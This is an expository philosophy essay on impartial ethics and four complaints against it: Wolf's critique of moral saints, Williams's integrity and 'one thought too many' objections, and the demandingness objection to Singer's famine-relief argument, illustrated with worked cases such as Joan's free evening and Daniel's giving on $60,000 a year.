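# Moral saints, integrity and the demandingness objection to impartial ethics

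## Impartial ethics and four complaints against it

Impartial ethics is any view on which everyone's good counts equally in deciding what a person ought to do, regardless of their relationship to that person. Utilitarianism is the best-known example, and in its strictest form it requires each person to do as much good as possible in every choice. Philosophers have raised four complaints against such views. Susan Wolf, an American philosopher, argued in 1982 that people don't have good reason to want a morally perfect life. Bernard Williams (1929–2003), a British philosopher, argued that impartial theories undermine a person's integrity and, separately, that they require a justification where people should simply act from love. The fourth complaint, the demandingness objection, is that a theory that requires so much must be false. Its usual target is Peter Singer's argument that affluent people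 must give away far more than they do.

### The basic terms

Impartiality is a familiar requirement of some roles. A referee whose daughter is playing must not favour her, though nobody minds if he drives only her home afterwards. Impartial ethics applies the referee's standard to everything he does, including the drive home. He then needs a justification for driving only her that counts every child's good equally, and he may well have one, since they live together. Partiality is giving extra weight to one's own projects, family or friends. A father is partial, for example, when he pays for his daughter's swimming lessons although a neighbour's child would gain more from them.

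Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right only if no available alternative has better consequences, judged impartially. Someone with £50 to give might choose between a clinic that would use it to treat two patients and one that would use it to treat five. If nothing else differs, giving to the first clinic is wrong on this view, even though it does good.

The definition leaves open what makes consequences better. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that ranks consequences by the total well-being in them. If a council has forty hours of respite care to share between two families, a utilitarian looks for the split that produces the most total well-being. A consequentialist who also values equality might accept a smaller total for an even split. Utilitarians differ over what to assess in this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006)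 lists acts, rules, motives and social structures. The four complaints apply most strongly to the version that assesses acts.

Everyday morality includes options and constraints, which act consequentialism in its plain form does not. An option is a moral permission to do less than the impartially best act. For example, most people think they may spend Sunday gardening even if an afternoon at a food bank would do more good. A constraint is a moral prohibition on certain acts even when they would do more good. Most people think they may not take £100 from a neighbour's wallet for a charity, however much better the charity would use it.

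### Urmson's soldier

Where there are options, a person can do more than she has to. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not required. The word comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), and Catholic theologians used the idea to separate commandments, which bind everyone, from counsels of perfection, such as selling all one has. Luther and Calvin rejected the idea because they held that nobody can do even all that God requires. The Oxford philosopher J. O. Urmson began the secular debate in 1958 with his article "Saints and Heroes".

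Urmson's best-known example is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade and saves his comrades at the cost of his life. Moral philosophers had commonly sorted acts into the required, the forbidden and the permitted. Annas (2016), in *Virtue and Heroism*, gives ordinary instances: caring for one's family is required, theft is forbidden, and having cereal for breakfast, which is neither, is permitted. The soldier's act is not forbidden, but it was not his duty either. Pybus summarized the point in *'Saints and Heroes'*, her 1982 reply to Urmson, by saying that nobody could tell the other soldiers that they should have done what he did. Urmson thought of duty as a minimum that people need from one another to live together and can exact like a debt. The soldier's act must then be classed as permitted, which means that, like eating cereal, it was all right to do and all right not to do,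 a description Annas finds inadequate and even insulting.

Urmson concluded that the scheme needs a further category, which is roughly what is "good to do but not wrong not to do". The common formula "good to do but not bad not to do" is slightly off, because it may be very bad if nobody covers the grenade. The category also includes much smaller things than heroism. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Supererogation* (2013) mentions minor favours and forgiveness, and compares the idea to the extra credit teachers give.

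Pybus denied that any acts go beyond duty. To praise someone morally, she argued, is to hold that people ought to be like that, and a person who calls something a moral ideal but feels no obligation to pursue it is confused. On her account, the praise commits us to the disposition behind the act rather than to the act itself, so each of us ought to be as brave as is humanly possible in whatever situations we face. This standard is still very high, but it concedes a good deal to Urmson, since the other soldiers need not have done wrong by not throwing themselves on the grenade.

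Her reply relies on the general principle that whatever is good ought to be done. The argument for it is that we have a reason to do any good act, and the reasons for the best available act outweigh the reasons for anything else, so leaving it undone must be wrong. The usual answer is that "ought" has two uses. "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" is a recommendation that a person may decline, while "you ought to attend the faculty meeting" may be a demand. A person always ought to do the best act in the first sense, but it takes a further argument to show that they ought to do it in the second. This answer seems right, but it shows only that duty could require less than the best, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants that defenders of supererogation still have to explain why it does.

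Annas adds a difficulty based on what heroes say about their own acts. Urmson thought that a surviving soldier who claimed only to have done his duty would be showing false modesty, "for we know, and he knows, that he has done more than duty requires". Yet people who sheltered Jews during the Holocaust said afterwards that they had done what anybody should do. Their testimony is good evidence of how the choice looked to them but weaker evidence of what morality requires of everybody, because many such people would probably say, if asked, that they wouldn't expect the same of others in their place.

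An act consequentialist does not recognize the extra category. If covering the grenade will save five people and nothing else will, it has the best consequences, and the soldier must do it. Every other soldier within reach has the same duty until one of them acts. If it would save only one comrade, with no more to live for than the soldier himself, the gain at best equals the loss, and the sacrifice has no point. Annas observes that on theories of this kind the hero only does what is required, and everyone else does less. Some utilitarians have wanted to leave room for going beyond duty. John Stuart Mill praised good acts that are not obligatory, and modern "satisficing" versions require a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

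A consequentialist need not want soldiers to calculate consequences when a grenade lands at their feet. What makes an act right (the criterion of right) can differ from how one should think when choosing (the decision procedure). A driver who wants the quickest route, for example, may find it more reliably by following the signs than by estimating the traffic on every street. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that acts are right when they maximize well-being and still advise people to rely on habit, honesty and affection, because people who calculate constantly make mistakes, waste time and are hard to trust. This advice doesn't change the criterion, so an act that falls short of the best is still wrong, even if the person did well not to calculate.

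### One free evening

Joan, a bookkeeper, has a free Thursday evening and £200 she does not need for bills. She plays the viola in an amateur quartet that rehearses on Thursdays, and her viola needs £200 of repairs. Her brother is in hospital with a broken hip. Across town, a homeless shelter needs a cook, and a charity she trusts could do far more good with the £200 than the repairs would. In *Hip to Be Square*, a defence of moral saints, Ryan (2023) describes a simpler case of the same kind, in which someone gives up an evening at the theatre to help at a shelter. Assume that, if everyone's good counts equally, the best thing Joan can do is cook at the shelter and donate the money.

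If she does so this week and every week, and always looks for the most moral good she can do (moral maximization, for short), she comes close to what Wolf called a moral saint, "a person whose every action is as good as possible". She gives up the viola and anything else she might have done for its own sake, such as learning Italian or watching bad films. Wolf's complaint is that we should not wish to be like Joan, even if she is very happy and has done nothing wrong. The complaint concerns an ideal of life, and ideals work differently from duties. Strawson (1961), in *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, noted that people form various and conflicting pictures of how to live, and that the same person may be drawn to opposite ones at different times. Joan can admire both a nun and a concert soloist without thinking that anyone is obliged to be either. Wolf's complaint therefore counts against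 a theory of right action only if the theory commits its followers to the saint as their ideal.

Williams's first complaint concerns the quartet's place in Joan's life. She has played with the same three people for nineteen years, and the quartet is one of the things that make her life recognizably hers. Williams was concerned throughout his work that moral theory should not alienate people from such commitments. In an impartial calculation, the quartet is an amount of enjoyment to be weighed against the needs of the people at the shelter. On some Thursdays the quartet will outweigh those needs, perhaps because the shelter has cooks to spare. The complaint still applies then, because Joan may play only if the total comes out that way, and the total depends heavily on what other people do. Consequentialism implies negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what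 they fail to prevent as for what they do. If the regular cook stays home to watch football and Joan plays anyway, she is as responsible for the missed dinners as if she had locked the kitchen.

In another version of the case, the theory approves of what Joan would like to do. Her brother is miserable, the shelter has found a cook, and visiting the hospital is the best use of her evening. If someone asks why she went, she can answer that he is her brother, or she can add that in situations of this kind it is permissible to visit one's brother. Williams held that a person who needs the second answer has one thought too many. His own example was a man who rescues his wife. Joan gives up nothing she wanted to keep, and her brother gets his visit either way, so any fault lies entirely in her reason. A utilitarian will reply that Joan can use plain affection as her decision procedure, while the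 utilitarian criterion explains why her visit is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Williams, the objection holds at least against versions of utilitarianism that keep the decision procedure and the criterion "in communication with each other". The utilitarian reply therefore depends largely on whether Joan can believe the theory and still leave it out of her reasons.

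The demandingness objection concerns how much Joan must give up in the original case. She could bear to lose one Thursday and £200, but the shelter is short again next week, and next month she has another £200. Act consequentialism requires her to keep giving until a further sacrifice would harm her as much as it would help others. Williams saw the same danger in any morality built on general obligations to further good ends, which "will be waiting to provide work for idle hands". To keep her evening, Joan would have to claim a duty to herself, something he called fraudulent. The objection can be put as a short argument: if the theory is true, Joan does wrong by going to rehearsal; she does not do wrong; so the theory is false. A defender of large sacrifices will deny the second premise, and the dispute is mostly about who is entitled to it. Telling Joan to think about the theory less often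 may spare her some anxiety, but going to rehearsal would still be wrong under the theory.

### How the complaints come apart

Critics often press these complaints together, but a reply to one can leave the others unanswered. A theory that required only one evening a month and one per cent of Joan's income would not be demanding. But if it also held that love for a brother is a reason only when a general rule permits it, and that a good person keeps the rule in mind, Williams's complaint about the extra thought would still apply in full.

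A morality can also demand a great deal while letting people act for partial reasons. In some families the unmarried daughter has been expected to give up her work and nurse her parents for as long as they live. That is a far greater sacrifice than Thursdays, yet her only reason is that they are her parents. This code is partial, but an impartial theory could be as demanding and still leave room for such reasons. It could require Joan to give up nine-tenths of her income and all but one of her evenings, and leave her free to spend that evening with her brother simply because he is her brother.

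Integrity can be at stake even when the sacrifice is tiny. If Joan has been a vegetarian for thirty years and the best thing she can do for the shelter is to spend ten minutes advertising its hog roast, she loses only ten minutes, but she is troubled by having to promote something she has lived her life against. A theory with generous options, on which nobody ever has to volunteer, may still rank a life spent wholly at the shelter as the best anyone can live. Urmson's category leaves Joan free to stay at home, but it doesn't answer Wolf's objection to ranking that life highest.

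Other moral theories face these complaints as well as consequentialism. Williams aimed the complaint about the extra thought at systematic morality in general, and he also counted Kantian ethics, which derives duties from a moral law that applies to every rational agent, as impersonal. Wolf's complaint covered Kantian saints as well as utilitarian ones. Kantians may hope to avoid the charge of demandingness because they treat beneficence, the duty to do good to others, as an "imperfect" duty that leaves a person some choice about when and whom to help. But that choice does not make the duty weaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Hale argued in 1991 from imperfect duties alone that a person called on to give her holiday money to relieve suffering in Africa has a duty to give it. Pybus based her own severe standard on the virtues, without appealing to the best total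 outcome.

Kantians are best protected against Williams's complaint about integrity, at least in the form that rests on negative responsibility. They can hold that Joan would wrong the people at the shelter by locking the kitchen, and that if another cook spends the evening watching football, that is primarily the other cook's fault.

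## Singer's argument that the affluent must give far more

Most people would blame a man who let a child drown in shallow water to keep his clothes clean, even though he did nothing to put the child there. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that affluent people who ignore a famine are in much the same position. He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Britain, one of the more generous countries, had given £14.75 million, while its share of the development costs of Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million.

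### The premises and the pond

The argument runs as follows:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they lack food, shelter or medical care.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. By giving to relief organisations, affluent people can prevent such suffering and death, and much of what they would give up is not of comparable moral importance.
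4. Therefore affluent people ought to give that money away, and it is wrong of them to keep it.

The second premise is Singer's strong principle. He also offered a moderate one, under which we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Joan's nineteen years of quartet playing surely have some moral significance, so under the moderate principle she may spend £200 on repairing her viola. But her playing is not comparable in importance to a child's life, so the strong principle requires her to give the money away if it would help to save one. Singer thought that the strong principle was correct, and that even the moderate one would change our lives a great deal.

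On Singer's argument, much of what people call charity is a duty. Someone who buys new clothes to look well dressed, when the old ones are warm enough, does wrong if the money could have kept another person from starving. Singer denied that famine relief is supererogatory, but he did not reject Urmson's category altogether. Making other people as happy as possible, for instance, might still be supererogatory.

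Singer illustrates the principle with a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a death. Singer's later book *The Life You Can Save* (2009) adds that the child is a toddler, nobody else is about, and the rescuer will ruin a new pair of shoes. Nearly everyone agrees that he must wade in. Singer argues that the second premise best explains this duty, and that his readers therefore already accept it, whether or not they have noticed, and cannot fairly drop it when it demands more of them. This inference can be challenged, because other principles also explain the duty. One is that people must make a sacrifice of this size when they come across an emergency, which happens perhaps once in a lifetime.

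Singer was inclined towards utilitarianism, but he left total well-being out of his premises so that the argument would also appeal to people who were not utilitarians. In a world without serious suffering, his principle would require nothing, whereas a utilitarian would still have to make contented people happier. The principle also leaves room for moral constraints, because a person can be excused from helping if it would require doing something wrong in itself. In a postscript to the article, Singer explained that he had left readers to decide, within limits, what is morally significant. He also quoted the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that the rich owe their surplus to the poor.

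However, the strong principle assumes impartiality. Singer denied that people may give extra weight to their own interests simply because those interests are theirs. Someone who believes in options thinks that Joan may repair her viola however much good the charity could do with the money. They have no reason to accept the principle unless Singer's pond example convinces them.

### What the principle costs on $60,000 a year

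Singer's argument relies on an estimate of what it costs to save a life. GiveWell, an American organisation, researches charities and directs donations to the most cost-effective ones it can find. Its *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, puts the estimated cost of saving a life at $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through medicine to prevent malaria, $4,500 through cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 through mosquito nets. These are averages for the grants GiveWell directed from 2022 to 2024.

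Suppose that Daniel, a surveyor with no dependants, takes home $60,000 a year. He spends $22,000 on basic needs, including a studio flat, food, health care and travel to work, and saves $10,000 for his old age. Another $14,000 goes on things that matter to him, mainly piano lessons, storage for his late father's books and trips to see old friends. The remaining $14,000 goes on things that he would admit do not matter much, such as replacing his car every third year. If each $4,500 saves one child, his gifts add up like this:

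| Gifts in the year | Money left | What the latest gifts cost him |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46,500 | The newer car and other things he hardly values |
| 6 | $33,000 | Piano lessons, the books, trips to see friends |
| 8 | $24,000 | Most of his saving for old age |
| 10 | $15,000 | The studio flat; he rents a room and eats cheaply |

Under the moderate principle, Daniel can stop after the third gift, when he has given 22.5 per cent of his income, because a fourth would take money from the piano lessons or the trips. This limit depends on his own view of what matters. The philosopher John Arthur objected that moral significance needed more explanation, and Singer conceded that a person could count even fashionable clothes as significant without being obviously irrational. Singer therefore came to think the moderate principle makes the duty too easy to avoid. He still expected most people to admit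 that they spend a lot of money on things that have no moral significance by their own standards, as Daniel does.

The strong principle requires much more of Daniel, because piano lessons, a more comfortable old age and a flat of his own are not comparable in importance to a child's life. Singer put the limit at "marginal utility", the level at which another gift would cause the giver and his dependants as much suffering as it relieved. He accepted that this would reduce a person to very near the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee. Daniel will probably have to stop sooner so that he can keep giving. An eleventh gift would leave him $10,500, and if he lost his job because he was living on so little, he could not make ten more gifts next year. The principle also applies to his time, since Singer held that in present conditions people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering.

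In *The Life You Can Save*, Singer replaced "comparable" with "nearly as important", which is slightly more lenient. Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, takes the new wording to protect only the basic necessities of a healthy life. On this reading, Daniel could stop at about the eighth gift, when he would have little left besides his studio flat.

### Whether the money saves anyone

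Philosophers who engage with the argument often reject the third premise, on which donations prevent deaths. The estimates behind it are certainly uncertain. GiveWell calls its own cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. In GiveWell (2024), a worked example for malaria medicine in Nigeria shows how many steps lie between a donation and a life:

- At about $1.37 for each monthly course, $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses, enough to protect 498 young children through a malaria season.
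- Without the medicine, about 4.1 children in the protected population, which includes some older children, would die of malaria in a year, 2.9 of them during the season.
- The medicine prevents an estimated 46 per cent of those seasonal deaths, or about 1.3.
- Because the donation leads other funders to move some of their money elsewhere, GiveWell reduces the total to one life.

An error at any step would change the estimated cost of saving a child. But if the true cost were $9,000, Daniel's first three gifts would save one or two children instead of three, and even the moderate principle would still require him to make them. Such errors would excuse him from giving only if they were very large, for example if aid did as much harm as good overall. The philosopher Garrett Cullity examined that charge at length in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004) and rejected it.

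A donor also never meets the child he saves, and there may be no particular child who would have died without his donation. Cullity argued in *Saving Lives* (2004), a chapter of the same book, that affluent people as a group are required to help, and that fairness requires each of them to contribute even if one contribution makes no significant difference to anyone. On this account, the duty to give is less like the duty at the pond, where one man's action determines whether one child lives.

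A common worry in the 1970s was that famine relief only postpones starvation while the population keeps growing. Singer replied that people who believed this should give to population programmes instead. In the postscript he went further and saw a serious case for refusing aid to countries that did nothing to slow their population growth. His principle thus requires whatever prevents the most harm, which may not be direct rescue of the kind in his pond example.

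### Whether distance matters

Singer thought that distance in itself made no moral difference. Being near somebody may make us more likely to help, he wrote, but that does not show that we have a greater duty to do so. Being near can also make us better at judging what is needed, which once gave people a good reason to look after the poor of their own town. But by 1971 relief organisations had observers in the field who could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on his own street. Singer also denied that anyone's duty is reduced when other people could help but do not, though defenders of fair shares dispute this.

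Peter Unger, an American philosopher, supported Singer with a pair of cases in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one, a man who has restored a vintage car comes across a stranger with a badly bleeding leg. Taking him to hospital would soak the leather seats in blood and cost more than $5,000 in repairs, so the driver leaves him there, and the stranger loses the leg. In the other, someone throws away an appeal from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, although a cheque for $100 would keep more than thirty children from dying soon. People tend to condemn the driver and excuse the person who threw away the appeal. Yet the donation would have cost far less and prevented far more harm, and the stranger had injured himself through carelessness while trespassing. Unger concluded that our reactions depend heavily on how conspicuous a need is, and that this has no moral importance.

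His price of about $3 a child was much too low, since GiveWell's lowest current estimate is roughly a thousand times higher. But the comparison still holds, because a donor can save a life for about what it would have cost the driver to save a leg, roughly $5,000.

Frances Kamm, another American philosopher, objected to comparing the pond with a famine because the two cases differ in so many ways. The pond involves one child, one possible rescuer and direct action, while a famine involves millions of victims, millions of possible donors and an organisation in between. She argued that to find out whether distance matters, one has to keep everything else the same. In one of her pairs of cases, a traveller abroad is the only person who knows about a drowning child and can help, by putting money into a machine that operates rescue equipment. The child is close by in one version and in a distant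 part of the same country in the other. Kamm judged that the duty to the nearby child was stronger.

Kamm's method is better than directly comparing the pond with a famine, but the difference it reveals seems small, and some readers will not feel it at all. She also did not claim that we owe distant strangers nothing. Distance would excuse Daniel from his first three gifts only if it cancelled the duty almost entirely, because all he gives up is a newer car and other things he hardly values.

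### One child after another

It is harder for Singer to deal with the fact that the demand repeats. A person who wades into the pond can go home after the rescue, but after his first gift Daniel has to decide whether to make a second. In a review of Cullity's *The Moral Demands of Affluence* that shares the book's title, Brand-Ballard explains Cullity's distinction between two ways of reasoning from one rescue to many. Someone who reasons iteratively treats each further life as though it were the first, while someone who reasons aggregatively takes into account what they have already given. If Daniel reasons iteratively about a seventh gift, he compares a child's life with $4,500 of savings. If he reasons aggregatively, he can also consider that he has already given $27,000 this year, and that this may be enough.

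The best argument for iteration is that Daniel would have to justify a refusal to the seventh child, who needs help as badly as the first did and gains nothing from his having helped the other six. Cullity thought that aggregative reasoning goes wrong by treating all the needy as one large recipient, as if a payment to one of them were a payment to all. Iterative reasoning leads to what he called the Extreme Demand, that a person must keep contributing until there are no more lives to save, or until the next contribution would by itself be a large enough sacrifice to excuse a refusal. The first condition will not be met soon. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, most of them from preventable causes, and the organisation expects the programmes it funded in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives.

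In 2015 Timmerman built a case around this repetition. Hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes until she goes to the bank and stops them. On the way she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child. Each rescue takes about five minutes and therefore costs her $200, and once she enters the bank all the remaining children will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life. Under Singer's second premise, Lisa must go on rescuing children until she has lost her house, her car, her books and nearly everything else. She can never rebuild her life, because each day's earnings could save more children.

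Timmerman holds that Lisa may stop the hackers early enough to afford an evening at the theatre on at least one day in the next eighty years. The second premise allows no such exception, so one permissible evening makes it false. He does not deny that she must rescue children, and he is inclined to think she must rescue a great many. He thinks the original pond case misleads us because we imagine it as a rare event. We agree that a person must sacrifice $200 once, but Singer takes us to have agreed that a person must do so whenever it would save a child.

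An impartial consequentialist will answer that Lisa may not go to the theatre while children drown. Timmerman accepts that his case will not move such a person, but Singer wanted to convince people who were not already consequentialists. Singer might also say, as he has elsewhere, that intuitions about strange cases are unreliable. But the judgement about the single pond is also an intuition, and without it he has little support for the second premise.

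Timmerman seems right that a duty to save one child does not establish a duty to keep giving until any further sacrifice would be comparably important. But his objection is much less effective against the moderate principle, which may already permit Lisa one last evening at the theatre if it matters to her. It is difficult to see why she may leave a child in the water for a slightly newer car, which by her own account she hardly cares about. The $200 price also makes her position look worse than a real donor's, because a $90 ticket is nearly half the cost of saving a life at Lisa's ponds but about one-fiftieth of the cost at GiveWell's figures.

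Lisa's case gives us an intuition against unlimited repetition but doesn't explain why we may decline to save the next child. Cullity tried to supply an explanation. When we pull a drowning man out of a river, part of our reason is that he will return to his friends, his projects and the other things that make his life good. However, we have no duty to help people get what it would be wrong for them to have. For example, nobody ought to fix a gangster's jammed gun. Under the Extreme Demand, a life with much room for friendship and personal projects is wrong while there are still lives to save. The man's interest in such a life would then give us no reason to rescue him, although it plainly does. The demand therefore undermines the judgements about rescue that seemed to support it.

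Cullity concluded that people may pursue a good if it is important enough that others would have a duty to help them keep it. Daniel could keep his friends and his piano, but probably not his habit of replacing his car. In *Requirement* (2004), the chapter on practical results, Cullity calls his view "not puritanical" but still demanding.

Brand-Ballard was not persuaded, and offered a case of his own. In it, you drop a bag of diamonds into a river. You stole most of them but own the rest. Your interest in the diamonds you own is still some reason for me to retrieve the bag, even if the theft is a stronger reason not to. Likewise, the drowning man's friendships are still a reason to save him, even if he ought to spend less time on them and more on helping others. The gangster is different because his aim is wrong in itself. At most, Brand-Ballard thinks, the Extreme Demand implies that we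 should save the more altruistic of two drowning people when we cannot save both.

This reply seems strong, and Cullity's argument faces a further difficulty. Most of the children whom GiveWell's charities save will grow up with little to spare, so even the Extreme Demand would hardly forbid them friendships and music. Their interest in these things gives a donor a good reason to save them. Cullity's argument therefore does not seem to exempt Daniel from meeting the needs of the people he would actually be helping.

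### What Singer has asked for in public

Singer's public requests have generally become more modest. In a 1999 article for the *New York Times Magazine*, he stayed close to his principle, reckoning that an American household needed about $30,000 a year for necessities and should give away as much of the rest as it could. For a household with an income of $50,000, that meant about $20,000. *The Life You Can Save* set a much lower standard of roughly 5 per cent of income for people who are financially comfortable. Its scale began at 5 per cent for Americans who earned a little over $100,000 and applied higher rates to the portions of income above that, up to a third of anything over about $10 million. It asked for less from people on lower incomes. An organisation of the same name, which Singer founded, promotes this kind of giving and reports that it directed $20 million to charities in 2025.

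Even at the full 5 per cent, Daniel would give $3,000 a year, which is less than GiveWell's lowest current estimate of the cost of saving a life. Over a forty-year career he would save about 27 children, compared with about 400 if he gave enough to save ten children a year.

Singer asks for less because he thinks a very high standard discourages people. If morality seems to require nearly everything they have, many will decide there is no point in trying, and the poor will receive less than they would under an easier rule. In 1972 he had considered a similar argument from Urmson and the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held that a moral code should not go too far beyond what ordinary people can manage. He replied that what people can manage depends greatly on what others around them do and expect. In a society that regarded a wealthy man who gave 5 per cent to famine relief as very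 generous, he wrote, a proposal to give half would naturally seem absurd. By 2009 he was asking comfortable people for the same 5 per cent, though he hoped widespread giving would make higher standards possible later.

The two positions are consistent because Singer had already distinguished what we should require of others from what we ourselves ought to do, and a public standard of 5 per cent concerns only what we should require. A utilitarian can defend that standard by its results, like any other decision procedure, and Singer was open with his readers that his own principle requires more. If Daniel gives his $3,000, Singer will praise him but still think he ought to give most of the rest.

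## The moral saint as an ideal of life

Suppose that Daniel gave away everything Singer's strong principle requires, and did it gladly. Singer would have no complaint against him. Wolf would not accuse him of doing wrong either, but she would doubt that he should want such a life, or that his friends should want it for him. Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, wrote that she did not know whether there were any moral saints, but that if there were, she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were among them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

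1. A moral saint makes every action as morally good as possible, so a commitment to the welfare of others or of society dominates the saint's life.
2. Such a person cannot pursue nonmoral interests, or cultivate certain nonmoral traits, for their own sake.
3. Many of these interests and traits are real excellences, which people are right to admire and strive for.
4. It is as good for a person to strive for an ideal that includes them as to strive for sainthood, or even better.
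5. Therefore people have no special reason to want to be moral saints.

"Nonmoral" here means neither morally good nor morally bad in itself, like skill on the viola. Wolf sometimes drew the stronger conclusion that it is good not to be a moral saint. That follows only if the other ideals are better than sainthood, not merely as good.

### What a saint has to leave out

Wolf described two kinds of saint. The Loving Saint finds his happiness in the happiness of others, much as most people find theirs in comfort, interesting work and the company of friends. The Rational Saint wants the same things as everyone else, but gives them up out of duty and feels the loss. Either saint in Joan's place would leave the quartet for the shelter, but only the Rational Saint would miss the music. Wolf expected the two to seem much alike to others, since both would have to be patient, considerate, even-tempered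 and very slow to think badly of anyone.

Moral saints miss out on some things for lack of time. Someone who spends every free hour feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam is not reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. Wolf thought that a good life need not include any particular one of these, but that a life with nothing of the kind seems barren. A saint may play golf if a game will secure a large donation, and it is better still if he enjoys it. But he can treat his golf only as a "happy accident", and he has no reason to work on his swing for its own sake.

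Other traits go "against the moral grain", so a saint could not cultivate them even with plenty of time. Wolf's main example is sarcastic wit. She argued that enjoying it requires being somewhat resigned to people's faults, whereas a saint should look for the best in people and keep trying to improve things while there is any hope. He may enjoy the wholesome sitcom *Father Knows Best*, but he can't laugh at a Marx Brothers film with a good conscience. Gourmet cooking is difficult for him because nobody could plausibly justify putting so much labour into a duck pâté in pastry when the same labour could do good elsewhere. People who cook such things have decided not to justify everything they do against better uses of their effort, and Wolf held that a saint will never make this decision.

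An obvious reply is that any great ambition crowds out other things. An Olympic swimmer doesn't have much time for the oboe either, and being well-rounded is hardly worth more than all the moral virtues together. Wolf answered that the wish to be as good as possible dominates a life in a different way. The swimmer's desire to swim is stronger than her other desires. The saint's desire to be good is also higher than his others, because he judges them by it. A swimmer who misses a friend's wedding for a race might have chosen the wedding, whereas a saint who gives up a fishing trip to help someone is obeying an imperative and never had the trip as a serious option.

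Wolf found this disturbing in both kinds of saint. The Loving Saint gives up fishing so easily that she wondered whether he ever loved it. The Rational Saint does love fishing but never lets himself go, and she suspected him of a pathological fear of damnation or of self-hatred. She thought both saints seem to lack a personal self or deny having one. She saw something similar in people who live entirely for beauty or for themselves, but few would recommend those ideals, because living up to them would be plainly immoral.

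*Why does extreme altruism make people feel uncomfortable?* (World Economic Forum, 2016) suggests that the altruists in Larissa MacFarquhar's book *Strangers Drowning* may put us off only because they make us look bad by comparison, and describes them as "a standing reproach to our own way of life". Wolf accepted that reluctance to criticize ourselves explains some of the dislike, and she agreed that this dislike is no argument against the moral saint. His lack of qualities we happen to enjoy is no argument against him either. Her case depends on the claim that some of these qualities are good and that we ought to like them. Groucho Marx's wit, for example, was an accomplishment, and a person who sees nothing in it has failed to recognize something good.

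### Roses for a utilitarian

Wolf argued that, by utilitarian standards, a committed utilitarian should aim to be a saint himself, even though talents and hobbies make people happier. She agreed that he would not want everyone to be a saint, since a world of saints would probably be less happy than a world of people with varied ideals. But his neighbours would gain only a little if he were better company, while the sick and the starving would gain vastly more if he devoted himself to them. He could keep his aspirations to himself to avoid making anyone uncomfortable, but Wolf thought this would be hypocritical and condescending.

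A utilitarian might do more good over the years if he allowed himself a few hours a week for music or gardening. Wolf thought this helped only slightly, because the hours would have to be few and he would have to be willing to give them up whenever they stopped serving the general interest. He would also value these pleasures "under the description 'a contribution to the general happiness'", though not as mere means, since his enjoyment is itself a small part of that happiness. Other people love literature for its insight into human nature, or grow roses because roses are beautiful. Someone who loves roses for their beauty may refuse to exchange them for a hobby that would produce more happiness. She thinks that roses make her happy because they are worth loving, and that the utilitarian is wrong to think they are worth loving because they make people happy. Wolf borrowed Williams's phrase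 and said that the utilitarian has "one thought too many".

The problem with the utilitarian's love of gardening must be partly how often he has reason to give it up, and not only that his love is conditional. A woman may love sailing and still be ready to sell her boat if her son falls seriously ill, and nobody would call her love of sailing shallow. She will probably never have to sell it, but the utilitarian nearly always has reason to stop gardening, because somebody always needs help more than he needs roses. Wolf's objection is therefore strongest in a world with as much unmet need as ours. In a much happier world, a utilitarian might garden for decades without having to ask whether he should stop.

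### Two readings of Kant

Wolf thought Kant's ethics could be read in two ways. Kant held that we should act only on principles we could will everyone to follow, and that we should never treat people merely as means. He also said we have duties to adopt other people's ends as our own and to perfect ourselves, and that virtue is an ideal we can never reach but must always approach.

If these last duties have no upper limit, a Kantian saint is in much the same position as a utilitarian one. He has to value his talents as expressions of respect for the moral law. Wolf called this motive noble, but said we don't expect it to be why someone wants to dance like Fred Astaire, and we don't hope it is why a father cares for his son.

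On the other reading, a person is morally perfect if she never breaks a limited set of rules and gives a limited part of her energy to helping others. Joan could then be perfect and still rehearse on Thursdays. Wolf liked this, although she noted that Kant also wanted us to keep our passions calm enough not to disturb our reasoning, which would somewhat restrain Joan's love of music. Her main objection was that the theory limits how good anyone can be. If Joan is already perfect, a woman who gives up everything for the poor cannot be morally better than Joan. Wolf thought it no less rational to model oneself on Katharine Hepburn or Jane Austen than on Mother Teresa, but she thought it absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was the morally better person.

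Wolf considered two ways of defending such a limit and rejected both. The first is that altruism earns no further praise beyond a certain point. Any such point seemed arbitrary to her unless it came where altruists were worse off than everyone they were helping, which is more than even Singer's strong principle requires. The second is that morality is about something else, such as a social contract, and is connected with altruism only incidentally. Great generosity would then no longer be a natural extension of ordinary decency, which Wolf thought it plainly is.

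### The point of view of individual perfection

Moral goodness, then, has no upper limit, but we should not particularly want to be someone who pursued it without limit. One response is to change what counts as moral. If creativity and style were moral virtues, as they might be for a follower of Aristotle or Nietzsche, the morally best person would be much more appealing. Wolf declined to do this because it seems wrong to blame people for poor taste, and because no short list of ideals could cover all the good ways to live. She also thought that we hope people will do some things for reasons that have nothing to do with morality, however broadly we define it.

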